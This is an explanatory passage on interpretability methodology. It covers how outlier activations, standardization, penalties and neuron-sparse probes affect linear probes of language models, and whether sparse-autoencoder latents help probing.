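Activation dimensions in a network often differ enormously in scale, so a penalty or learning rate that suits one can be badly wrong for another. In many language models, a few outlier dimensions have values or variances far above all the others. A probe trained on these activations can rely mostly on those few dimensions and hardly use the rest.

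### How large the outliers are, and where they occur

Delisle and Tan (2026) trace part of the history of outlier activations in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between language-model activations. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described the most extreme values, which they called massive activations. By their definition, a model has massive activations if its largest activation magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude.

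*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) applied this definition to a wide range of models. The values typically emerge in the early layers, stay almost constant through the middle layers and shrink near the end. They always occupy the same few dimensions and appear on only a few kinds of token, usually the first token, punctuation, or words with little meaning, such as "of". Other tokens attend heavily to these tokens and get a nearly constant contribution from them.

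The largest activations differ greatly in size between models. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, while those in Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and became infinities. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured maximum values near 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. They probably missed Llama's massive activations, which occur mainly at a marker that opens every text, because they recorded activations only at words.

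Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. The table gives this share for the middle layer of five models.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

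The dominant direction's share depends as much on the layer as on the model. In Pythia-160M, the share is 10 percent after the first layer, 59 percent after the third and above 90 percent from the fourth to the eighth. In versions of the same network with random weights, it stays near 4 or 5 percent in every layer, so training produces the dominant direction.

### Why a huge constant is nearly harmless

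If dimension 7 equals 8,000 in every activation, a probe with weight w₇ adds 8,000w₇ to every score. This doesn't change the ranking of the emails, and lowering the constant b by the same amount cancels it exactly. As long as the software leaves b unpenalized, a fully trained probe is as good as it would be without the dimension. A dimension's effect on such a probe depends on how much it varies between examples.

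Massive activations are often nearly constant across texts. When Owen and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA-2-7B, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next token) rose from 5.1 to almost 9,000. When the researchers instead replaced the activations with averages computed from other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.1. The network depends on these large values, but they contain almost no information about the particular text.

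The variance comes mainly from mixing tokens that have the large value with tokens that do not. If 1 percent of activations have a value of 8,000 in some dimension and the others have values near zero, the dimension's standard deviation is about 800. A probe that always reads the same kind of token may avoid this problem, but one that averages over a whole email may not. A single spike of 8,000 on the first token adds 400 to the average of a 20-token email but only 40 to that of a 200-token email, so the average varies with email length even though the spike is constant. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports a related effect, in which pooling the early tokens of a prompt with later ones greatly increases the variation in activation norm.

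An activation's position in the text doesn't fully explain its coefficient on the first principal component. When Delisle and Tan replaced each coefficient with the average for its position, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss stayed at 2.60, but Qwen-2.5-7B's rose from 2.58 to 4.44.

### Distances, cosines and class averages

Some methods, such as cosine similarity, compare activations directly and have no constant to absorb an offset. If 4,095 dimensions have independent noise with variance 1 and the last always equals 100, two unrelated activations have a cosine of about 10,000/(10,000 + 4,095), or 0.71. If the last dimension always equals 1,000, the cosine is 0.996, so every pair of emails looks nearly identical, whatever they are about.

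Subtracting the average activation first removes this problem. The subtraction doesn't change Euclidean distance, because a shared constant cancels. But if the last dimension varies with a standard deviation of 300, it accounts for 96 percent of the average squared distance between two activations, and a classifier that looks for the nearest labelled example in effect uses only that dimension out of 4,096.

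A difference-of-means probe has the same weakness. In the two-cloud formula, the error depends on Q, the sum of the squared variances. With |μ| = 1.5, 4,096 equally noisy dimensions and 1,000 labels, accuracy was 81 percent. Adding one dimension with no signal and a standard deviation of 100 raises Q from about 4,000 to about 100 million, and accuracy falls to barely above 50 percent. The two class averages differ slightly in that dimension by chance, and the probe multiplies this difference by values in the hundreds.

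The clearest real example comes from *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), which tests whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question even when it gives a wrong one. The method takes questions the model can answer and averages the difference between the activations for correct and incorrect options. On a new question, it picks the option that scores highest along this direction. On Gemma-3, standardizing the activations first raised the method's accuracy from 0.389 to 0.735, where chance is 0.25. The lower figure is within the range of 0.28 to 0.40 that the method scored across eight models on questions they did not know, so an auditor who used raw activations could have concluded that Gemma-3 lacked knowledge that it had.

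### Slow learning in the smaller dimensions

Logistic regression can learn to give a noisy outlier dimension a tiny weight, but gradient descent may take a very long time to learn the weights of the other dimensions. At zero weights, the curvature of the loss along each dimension is a quarter of that dimension's average squared value. If the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges.

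Suppose dimension 1 is an outlier with a standard deviation of 100 and no signal. Dimension 2 averages +1 for spam and −1 for ordinary mail, with a noise variance of 1, so a probe that uses only this dimension is 84 percent accurate. The loss has a curvature of 2,500 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, so the learning rate has to stay below 0.0008. At a rate of 0.0004, the outlier's weight settles after about one step at a value that fits its chance correlation with the labels. The weight on dimension 2 should reach about 2 but at first grows by only 0.0002 per step. With 1,000 labels and a typical chance correlation, the probe is 51 percent accurate after 10 steps, 62 percent after 100 and 83 percent after 1,000. If the experimenter standardizes both dimensions, the probe reaches 84 percent after one step.

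Even a constant value can cause problems here, because the curvature depends on the squared value, not the variance. An uncentred dimension fixed at 8,000 has a curvature of 16 million, so subtracting the mean is worthwhile even when the dimension never varies.

More elaborate optimisers reduce the problem but do not remove it. Adam and AdamW adapt the step size for each weight, but a step of 0.001 in the weight of an outlier dimension with a standard deviation of 100 still typically moves the score by 0.1. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes vision-language models using the optimiser L-BFGS, calls standardization essential because without it the size of the activations dominates the optimiser's step, and probe accuracy reflects scale more than readable information.

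### What a penalty costs a small feature

The opposite problem arises when the signal is in a dimension with unusually small values. A dimension with a standard deviation of 0.01 needs 100 times the weight of one with a standard deviation of 1 to change the score by the same amount per standard deviation. Because the ridge penalty depends on the square of the weight, the penalty for the same contribution is 10,000 times as large.

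Suppose a probe is trained on two features and 1,000 labels. Feature A has a standard deviation of 1 and no signal. Feature B averages +0.01 for spam and −0.01 for ordinary mail, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01, so B alone supports 84 percent accuracy. The ideal weight on B is 200. With scikit-learn's default setting, C = 1, the penalty on the average loss is λ = 0.001, so a weight of 200 would add (0.001/2) × 200², or 20, to the loss. Even a perfect probe can lower the loss by only 0.69 compared with guessing. The penalized probe therefore gives B a weight of about 4.8, which makes B's contribution to the score so small that A's chance correlation with the labels can have a comparable effect.

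| Features | Accuracy, raw | Accuracy, standardized |
|---|---|---|
| B and one feature like A | 73% | 84% |
| B and 100 features like A | 53% | 82% |

In the second row, the default penalty makes a strong signal look like a null result. A much weaker penalty would also have let the raw probe detect the signal, provided the optimiser converged.

This example depends on the signal being in the small dimensions. If most dimensions are similar in scale and only a few are outliers, the penalty affects the ordinary dimensions about equally. It barely restrains the weights on the outliers, but a few extra weights among thousands do little damage. A ridge probe solved exactly may therefore work well despite the outliers. Li and Subramani used ridge regression with an exact formula and a very weak penalty, and do not mention standardization. Their probes identified the grammatical form of English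 words with 96 percent accuracy in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one component holds over 90 percent of the variance. Accuracy was 97 percent in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, where it takes about 2,000 components to reach the same share. However, they had about 55,000 words, and outliers might do more damage in a small experiment.

### Standardizing, and what it can break

Standardization replaces each value h_k with

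z_k = (h_k − m_k) / σ_k

where m_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of dimension k in the training set. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, write that most earlier probing studies used raw activations. They standardized theirs because the variances differed so much from layer to layer that raw probes might have been easier to train at some layers than at others. As they point out, standardization cannot change whether two classes are linearly separable, because any weighted sum of the raw values can be rewritten as a weighted sum of the standardized ones plus a constant.

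Standardizing the dimensions changes which weighted sum the probe finds. The penalty then treats all dimensions equally per standard deviation, and the optimizer can adjust all the weights at similar speeds. The widest-gap classifier also changes, because the width of the gap depends on the units of each dimension. Only a fully trained, unpenalized probe on overlapping classes gives the same predictions with or without standardizing.

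An experimenter should compute the means and standard deviations from the training data alone, and recompute them for each training fold when cross-validating. If a test set is mostly spam, standardizing it by its own mean moves the typical spam email close to zero, where the probe can no longer detect that it is unusual. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) avoids this by saving the training means and standard deviations with each probe and reusing them on every new dataset.

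Standardization can also hurt a probe by amplifying dimensions that hardly vary. In an earlier example, 100 directions had variance 1 and 3,996 had variance 0.001, and a difference-of-means probe with 100 labels was 89 percent accurate. If those directions are the activation's own dimensions, standardizing gives all 4,096 a variance of 1, and accuracy falls to 63 percent because noise that was nearly harmless has been amplified. Low-variance directions also caused much of the harm in Wang and Zhang's image probes.

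Standardizing a near-constant dimension can also cause errors on new data. If the dimension's standard deviation in training was 0.001 and a test email deviates from the training mean by 1, its standardized value is 1,000, which may outweigh everything else in the score. It is therefore best to use validation data to decide whether to standardize, as with the penalty strength.

### Mapping the weights back

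A probe trained on standardized activations computes s = Σ u_k z_k + c. Substituting the definition of z_k gives the same probe in terms of the raw activations:

w_k = u_k / σ_k

b = c − Σ u_k m_k / σ_k

For example, if a dimension has a mean of 300, a standard deviation of 2 and a standardized weight of 0.5, its raw weight is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, and it lowers the constant by 0.25 × 300 = 75. With these changes, the probe gives each email the same score on raw activations as on standardized ones. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations by standardizing the activations, keeping only their leading principal components and applying logistic regression. It then folds all three steps into one weight vector and one constant, so scoring a response takes a single weighted sum.

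Standardized weights are a better guide than raw weights to which dimensions a probe relies on, because a dimension that barely varies can have a huge raw weight and still contribute little to any score.

The difference becomes serious when researchers use the raw direction to intervene on the network, for instance by deleting it from the activations to see whether performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared how much activations vary along such directions and along random ones. In most cases, the probe's direction carried tens of times as much variance as a random one. But in a pretrained Mamba network fine-tuned to track whether a string of bits has an odd or even sum, it carried no more than a random direction does on average. Deleting it lowered accuracy by only 0.02 percent, whereas deleting every direction from which a linear probe could read the answer removed almost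 all of the network's accuracy. The probe's scores were fine, but the network hardly used its direction once it was mapped back to the original space.

### Clipping, leaving out tokens and removing components

Clipping limits how far any one value can move the score. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) standardizes its features with training statistics and then clips them at 5 standard deviations in either direction. This works well against the test email with a value of 1,000, but less well against massive activations, because they inflate the standard deviation. If a share f of examples have a spike and the rest are near zero, the spike lies √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the mean. That is about 10 if f is 1 percent but only 3 if f is 10 percent, so clipping at 5 reduces the spike only if fewer than one example in 26 has it.

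The spikes also shrink the ordinary values in that dimension during standardization. If 1 percent of examples have a spike of 8,000, ordinary variation of 1 shrinks to about 0.001, and the probe needs a large, heavily penalized weight to use any signal in it, as with feature B. Clipping the raw values before calculating the standard deviation avoids this, but it makes the probe slightly nonlinear, so its weights no longer map back exactly to the raw values.

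Leaving out the first token takes even less work. If a model reads from left to right and every text starts with the same marker, the marker's activation is always the same, so it carries no information about the text. Leaving it out reduced the dominant component's share of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B from 97 to 3 percent. But when Delisle and Tan turned off the marker, the share was still 91 percent after they left out the first token, because other tokens also had large values.

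Another option is to discard individual activations with extreme lengths. In two layers of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed those more than five times as long as the median. This removed only 0.8 percent of activations but reduced the dominant component's share from over 99 percent to about 3 percent. However, anything trained on the remaining activations may behave erratically on the discarded ones. When Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder on filtered GPT-2 activations and tested it on all tokens, its squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, much worse than predicting the average every time.

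One can also subtract the dominant component from every activation. Delisle and Tan tested this with probes for sentiment, emotion and news topic on eight models. Accuracy averaged 79 to 86 percent with the full activations, and subtracting the component changed it by less than 0.2 points. Probes given only the dominant component scored 38 to 40 percent, compared with about 35 percent for guessing among equal classes. A direction can therefore hold nearly all the variance while carrying very little information about the labels.

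Other properties do depend on it. Delisle and Tan also fitted ridge regressions to predict a token's position, how unexpected the next token was (its surprisal) and how uncertain the model was about it (entropy). The table gives R², the share of the variation between tokens that the regression explains in test data.

| Model and quantity | Full activations | Without the dominant component |
|---|---|---|
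| GPT-2, position | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, position | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, surprisal | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, entropy | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-1.4B, position | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In Llama, the component mostly marks the first token, and the word that follows it is hard to guess, which probably explains why removing the component made the prediction of surprisal worse. Removing it improved the prediction of entropy, even though the regressions used standardized inputs and a tuned penalty. Experimenters who remove a component should therefore report the score with and without it.

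### The same problem in sparse autoencoders

Delisle and Tan mainly study sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few active features, or latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how much of the variance it reproduces. If a single component holds a share w₁ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the share of variance it misses outside that component is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the share it misses overall. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B reproduced 99.96 percent of the variance overall but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant component.

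The dominant component also made the latents less repeatable. Autoencoders from different training runs rebuilt it from different sets of latents, which tended to rank among the most important latents in the dictionary. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. When Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on activations without the component and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–40 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the models with this problem.

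This repair hardly helped the probes. With 20 latents as inputs, average accuracy changed by less than one point on every model, and the largest change on any single task was about three points. The classifiers used the latents that best predicted the labels, which would tend to exclude latents that mainly rebuild an uninformative component.

### Few direct comparisons

Standardization is common, but there is little evidence on how much it helps probes of language models. Dingeto's gain on Gemma-3 is large, but it comes from one model and a difference-of-means method, which in theory should suffer most from unscaled dimensions. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, standardized the activations from which they predicted whether a model's answers were correct. But they used random forests, which split the data at a threshold in one dimension at a time, so rescaling the dimensions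 does not change their predictions. Delisle and Tan's probe results show the effect of removing a component, and the fitting procedure they describe already standardizes the inputs.

No one has yet compared logistic regression on raw and standardized activations from the same language model, with the penalty tuned separately for each type of input and all fits run to convergence. The EEG audit compared raw and standardized inputs for some of its probes, but on a very different kind of network. Until someone runs this comparison across several language models, a null result from raw activations with a fixed penalty or a short training run is weak evidence, especially in the middle layers of models such as Qwen, where the outliers are largest.

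## Why can a probe limited to a few neurons miss a feature?

The probes in earlier sections could give a weight to every activation dimension. A sparse probe can use only k of them, where k is usually between 1 and a few hundred. Researchers accept this limit to learn which neurons carry a piece of information, or because a probe with few weights has little capacity to memorize its training labels. But a sparse probe can score near chance on a feature that a full linear probe detects easily. More data will not fix this if the feature is spread thinly over thousands of neurons.

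### Features that do not line up with neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" only for the values that come straight out of a nonlinearity in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The nonlinearity acts on one neuron at a time, so the network benefits from aligning its features with single neurons. There is no such benefit in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, because one could rotate all its directions, adjust the network's weights to match, and leave the computation essentially unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect any single dimension of it to represent a feature such as spam, although many papers call these dimensions neurons too.

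Even in the MLP layers, there are probably more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 contains information about more people than it has neurons (5 million). A network can store the extra features by giving features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. At most d directions can be perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

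Superposition forces at least some neurons to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) points out that neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, when a set of perpendicular feature directions is rotated. Whatever the cause, a sparse probe limited to k neurons fails when the feature's direction is spread over many more than k neurons.

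### One feature across 4,096 neurons

The two-cloud model shows how much a probe can miss when it reads only a few neurons. Suppose that |μ| = 1.5, that μ points in a random direction, that all 4,096 dimensions are equally noisy, and that the experimenter has unlimited labels. The typical entry of μ is then 1.5/64, or 0.023. The largest entry is usually about 3.8 times as big, or 0.089, so a probe on the best single neuron has an accuracy of Φ(0.089), or 54 percent. For k neurons, the accuracy is Φ of the square root of the sum of their squared entries.

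| Neurons used (the best ones) | Share of \|μ\|² | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 54% | 0.55 |
| 8 | 2% | 59% | 0.62 |
| 64 | 12% | 70% | 0.77 |
| 512 | 50% | 86% | 0.93 |
| 4,096 | 100% | 93% | 0.98 |

A researcher who tested every neuron separately would get at most 54 percent accuracy and might conclude that the layer does not represent the feature. Even that score requires the best choice of neuron. A probe that uses 64 neurons picked at random reaches 57 percent.

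### Choosing the neurons

There are 11 billion ways to choose three neurons from 4,096, and finding the best subset is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The simplest shortcut ranks the neurons by the difference between their average values in the two classes and keeps the top k. Another trains a probe on all the neurons with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty grows at a constant rate as a weight moves away from zero, so any neuron that lowers the loss too slowly gets a weight of exactly zero. A ridge penalty barely grows near zero, so it leaves many tiny weights in place.

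Gurnee and colleagues added two methods. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe, drops the neurons with the smallest weights, retrains, and repeats until k neurons are left. Optimal sparse probing finds a provably best subset of k neurons, which is feasible only for small k. They then fitted a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons, whichever method had selected them.

To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first discarded the neurons with small mean differences, so their proof of optimality covers only the neurons that remained. This gap matters for null results because a neuron with no mean difference can still be valuable. A filter based on mean differences would have discarded the dimension in an earlier example that had equal class averages but raised accuracy from 58 to 84 percent by cancelling the noise in its neighbour.

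Choosing neurons also requires labels. A neuron's shift is half the difference between its class averages. With n labels in balanced classes, the measured shift has a standard error of 1/√n, and the largest of 4,096 pure-noise measurements is usually about 3.8 standard errors from zero. A neuron therefore stands out only if its true shift exceeds roughly 3.8/√n. That takes about 7 labels for a neuron with a shift of 1.5, but about 1,800 for the best neuron in the random-direction example, which has a shift of 0.089.

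With fewer labels, the probe mostly selects neurons that correlate with the label in the training set by chance. In the random-direction example with 100 labels, a difference-of-means probe is 55 percent accurate when restricted to the 64 highest-ranked neurons and 63 percent accurate when it uses all 4,096. With 1,000 labels, the accuracies are 62 and 81 percent.

### Dedicated neurons and shared ones

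Real features do not point in random directions relative to the neurons, at least in MLP layers. Gurnee and colleagues showed this in the founding study of sparse probing in large language models. They probed seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 features in ten categories, including the language of a text, parts of speech, and facts about people. In each layer, they varied k, the number of neurons each probe could use, between 1 and 256.

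Some features seem to have a dedicated neuron. One neuron was active almost only on French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in Go code. Setting the French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's prediction loss on French text by 8 percent and barely changed its loss on other text. In the largest model, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2 percent. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they could not prove that these neurons respond to only one feature, because any random sample of text would miss a sufficiently rare second feature.

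Other features were in superposition. The researchers probed for 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose two words mean something different together than apart. In the early layers, many neurons distinguished a compound almost perfectly from other pairs containing one of its words, but the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases on a wider range of text. No single neuron identified "social security", but the sum of three neurons' activations separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Superposition works well here because only one two-word phrase can end at any token, so two compounds never occur at the same token and interfere with each other.

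As a control, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons for each compound with the 50 best directions in a randomly rotated version of the layer. The neurons were more predictive, so the random-direction example underestimates how well a few neurons can predict these features. The example is probably more accurate for the residual stream.

A probe can score low with one neuron and high with several even without superposition. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe with k = 1 would then do badly and one with k = 3 would do well, although each neuron has a single clear meaning. Similarly, an "athlete" feature might consist of one neuron per sport, only one of which would be active for any given athlete.

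On average, representations became sparser as models grew, especially for programming languages and facts about people, but those for parts of speech and compound words barely changed. A larger model can also split a general feature into more specific ones. Where a small model has one neuron for words in capital letters, a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A single-neuron probe for capitals would then score worse on the larger model.

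### Is it the ranking or the classifier?

A sparse probe combines a ranking of the neurons with a classifier that reads the top k. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that earlier studies had mixed up the two, usually by judging a ranking by the accuracy of the same probe that produced it. A poor score could mean that the ranking had missed the right neurons or that the classifier could not use them.

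Researchers separated the effect of the classifier from that of the neuron ranking by testing two classifiers with the same seven rankings. One classifier was linear, and the other was Gaussian, which assumes that each dimension follows a bell curve. The rankings were one derived from each classifier, one based on mean differences, the reverse of these three, and a random order. The researchers tested these combinations on 156 cases. Each case was a grammatical attribute in one of nine languages at one of three layers of multilingual BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions.

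Only about half of the cases showed the expected order, with every proper ranking ahead of the random order and the random order ahead of the reversed rankings. In most of the others, one classifier did better with random neurons, or even with those ranked *least* informative, than the other did with its own best neurons. The Gaussian classifier usually did better for parts of speech, but it was also better at learning arbitrary labels for words, so part of its advantage was probably memorization. In other cases it scored lower than always guessing the most common class, because few of the informative dimensions followed a bell curve. Using it alone would have given a null result for an attribute that the linear classifier could predict from badly chosen neurons.

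With small sets of neurons, the linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with the one derived from its own weights. An experimenter who gets a null result from a sparse probe should therefore try at least one other ranking with the same classifier, and one other classifier with the same ranking. A random set of the same number of neurons is a useful baseline. If the probe is as accurate on the random set as on the chosen one, either the ranking has failed or the information is spread so evenly that the ranking hardly matters.

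### When a full linear probe can still read the feature

Using all the neurons solves the problem in the random-direction example, but superposition can in principle cause even a linear probe on all the neurons to miss a feature. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes linear superposition, in which a linear decoder can recover the feature, from nonlinear superposition, in which only a nonlinear decoder can.

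Shi and colleagues give a minimal example with two features in one dimension. Suppose the activation is h = f₁ − f₂, where both features are rarely active and never negative. Keeping only the positive part of h recovers f₁ almost perfectly, whereas the best linear decoder leaves half of f₁'s variance unexplained. This is less serious for a probe, which only has to classify. The rule "h is above a small threshold" detects f₁ correctly except when both features are active.

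In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) work out how many dimensions a layer needs for linear readout. They assume that the activation is a sum of m feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value, and that at most q features are active at once. They require one fixed set of linear probes to recover every feature to within an error ε for every combination of q active features.

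Their sufficient condition has a short proof. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/q, then q active features together change a reading by less than ε. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow as q² × log m, where the log m factor covers the pair with the largest overlap. Garg and colleagues also proved that any arrangement needs at least about (q²/log q) × log(m/q) dimensions, so none can do much better than random directions. A nonlinear decoder can work with about q × log(m/q). The lower bound still applies when the features are either on or off and the probe only has to put them on the correct side of a threshold.

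The number of features therefore matters far less than the number active at once, because the required dimensions grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas to a million features with 100 active at once, and gets about 920 dimensions for nonlinear readout and 20,000 for linear readout. A typical layer with 4,096 dimensions lies between the two. These figures are only rough guides because the calculation assumes that the formulas' unknown constants equal one.

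A probe has to read only one feature, and only on most of the inputs in a test set. Suppose 100 features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions are active at strength 1. Their combined interference with another feature has a standard deviation of √100/√4,096, or about 0.16. A threshold halfway between "off" (0) and "on" (1) is 3.2 standard deviations from either value, so the probe makes a mistake about once in 1,500 readings.

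*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that, for any fixed set of q active features, about q × log m dimensions are enough to read all m features correctly with high probability. The theorem assumes random directions, bounded feature strengths and limited noise that is independent of the features. With 4,096 dimensions, a million features and no noise, its conservative bound guarantees errors below 0.5 on all features at once, with 99 percent probability, for up to 26 active features.

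Real features do not have random directions. Vompa notes that features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This makes them easier to read when they appear together, but not when one appears without the other, as in "Christmas in July".

### New combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that linear probes fail on unusual combinations of features. Their example has three features in two dimensions, with two features active at a time. The training data include examples with features 1 and 2 active and examples with 2 and 3 active, but none with 1 and 3. The probe has to detect whether feature 1 is above 0.5.

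Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart and active features take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A probe whose direction is perpendicular to feature 2 ignores that feature. Its score is proportional to z₁ when features 1 and 2 are active, and to −z₃ when features 2 and 3 are active. With the threshold set at the score for z₁ = 0.5, it classifies all the training data correctly. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, the score is proportional to z₁ − z₃, so the probe misses three quarters of the positives and its accuracy falls to 62.5 percent. No linear probe can classify all three pairs correctly, because no direction in a plane is perpendicular to both feature 2 and feature 3. The activations still contain the information, since each one fits exactly one pair of features and one pair of values.

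The AUC in this example is 0.85, so part of the failure comes from the threshold. In larger simulations with up to 500 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that linear probes were about 83 percent accurate on combinations withheld from training, which is well above chance. A method that was given the true directions and searched for the few features that add up to each activation reached 97 percent. Nobody knows how often this loss of accuracy occurs in language models, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

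### Do sparse autoencoders repair the problem?

If features are directions rather than neurons, a sparse probe might work better with those directions as inputs. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find them. Each latent computes a weighted sum of the activation's dimensions and applies a threshold, so it is much like a linear probe already trained, without labels, on a large amount of text. An experimenter with ten spam emails would only have to find the spam latent instead of training a new probe.

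Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on their 113 datasets. They used published autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each dataset, they ranked the latents by mean difference, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. They compared these probes with five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression with a ridge penalty, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

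Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who chooses from a "quiver" of methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. They did this once with SAE probes in the quiver and once without. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test AUC. They chose methods by validation AUC because anyone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will get a good one by luck.

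| Setting | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of balanced data | Nothing (up to 1,024 examples) | SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5 to 95 percent positives | No meaningful average gain |
| Wrong labels | 0 to 50 percent of training labels flipped | No meaningful average gain |
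| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Ordinary logistic regression usually better |

In the last two settings, where validation scores were unreliable, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the scarce and unequal settings, an SAE probe scored higher in validation on up to 40 datasets, but choosing it did not improve performance on average. SAE probes may still have helped on particular datasets, but an experimenter would need a way to recognize those datasets beforehand, and the validation scores did not provide one.

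A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French for one of the shifted datasets, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A null result from this latent on French text would have been better evidence of a gap in the autoencoder than of a missing feature in Gemma.

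On CoLA, the grammar dataset whose labels often differed from those given by three language models, a single latent was much better than logistic regression at classifying the sentences with disputed labels. A probe with fewer weights is less able to fit wrong labels. But the two probes were about equally accurate on all the sentences, judged by the corrected labels, so the latent must have done worse on the sentences whose labels were right.

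Earlier positive results seem to have depended partly on weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, the probes beat a last-token baseline on 19.6 percent of 60 datasets, up from 2.2 percent. The share fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could also draw on all the tokens, through a learned weighting.

### The replies in 2026

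Barin-Pacela and colleagues accept these results but dispute the explanation. In their simulations, the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a thorough search for the best combination of latents did not help with the learned directions, but worked almost perfectly with the true ones. On this view, sparse features could still help probes, but current autoencoders have not found them.

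The evidence from language models is modest. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, a classical method for learning the directions averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, compared with 95.6 for a linear probe on raw activations and 94.6 for an autoencoder. With Pythia-70M, the averages were 92.4, 92.2 and 92.2, in the same order. Ordinary probes already score above 90 percent on these datasets, so the results can't show whether better directions would substantially improve a probe that performs near chance.

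Sparse autoencoder benchmarks are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) reran each test in SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, on the same autoencoder with five random seeds. In the older sparse-probing test, which has five datasets, two single-latent accuracies must differ by 3.5 points for the difference to be reliable. With the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues and a cross-validated penalty, 0.4 points are enough. This was the most reliable test Chanin examined, but it still did not rank similar autoencoders consistently. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three seeds each, and when the probes used 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each seed. Many claims that one autoencoder design is better than another depend on differences this small, although the main finding of Kantamneni and colleagues does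 not.

Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score for a latent is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found one of the network's own features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) asked why studies of SAE classifiers disagree. They agree that the choice of baseline matters, but caution that it may not explain every disagreement, because the studies also differ in model, data and method of selecting latents. They also describe two reasons why information can be present even when a latent is inactive. An autoencoder can split one concept across several latents, and a specialized latent can absorb part of a general one. For example, a latent for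 words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because a lion latent activates instead.

### Reading a failed sparse probe

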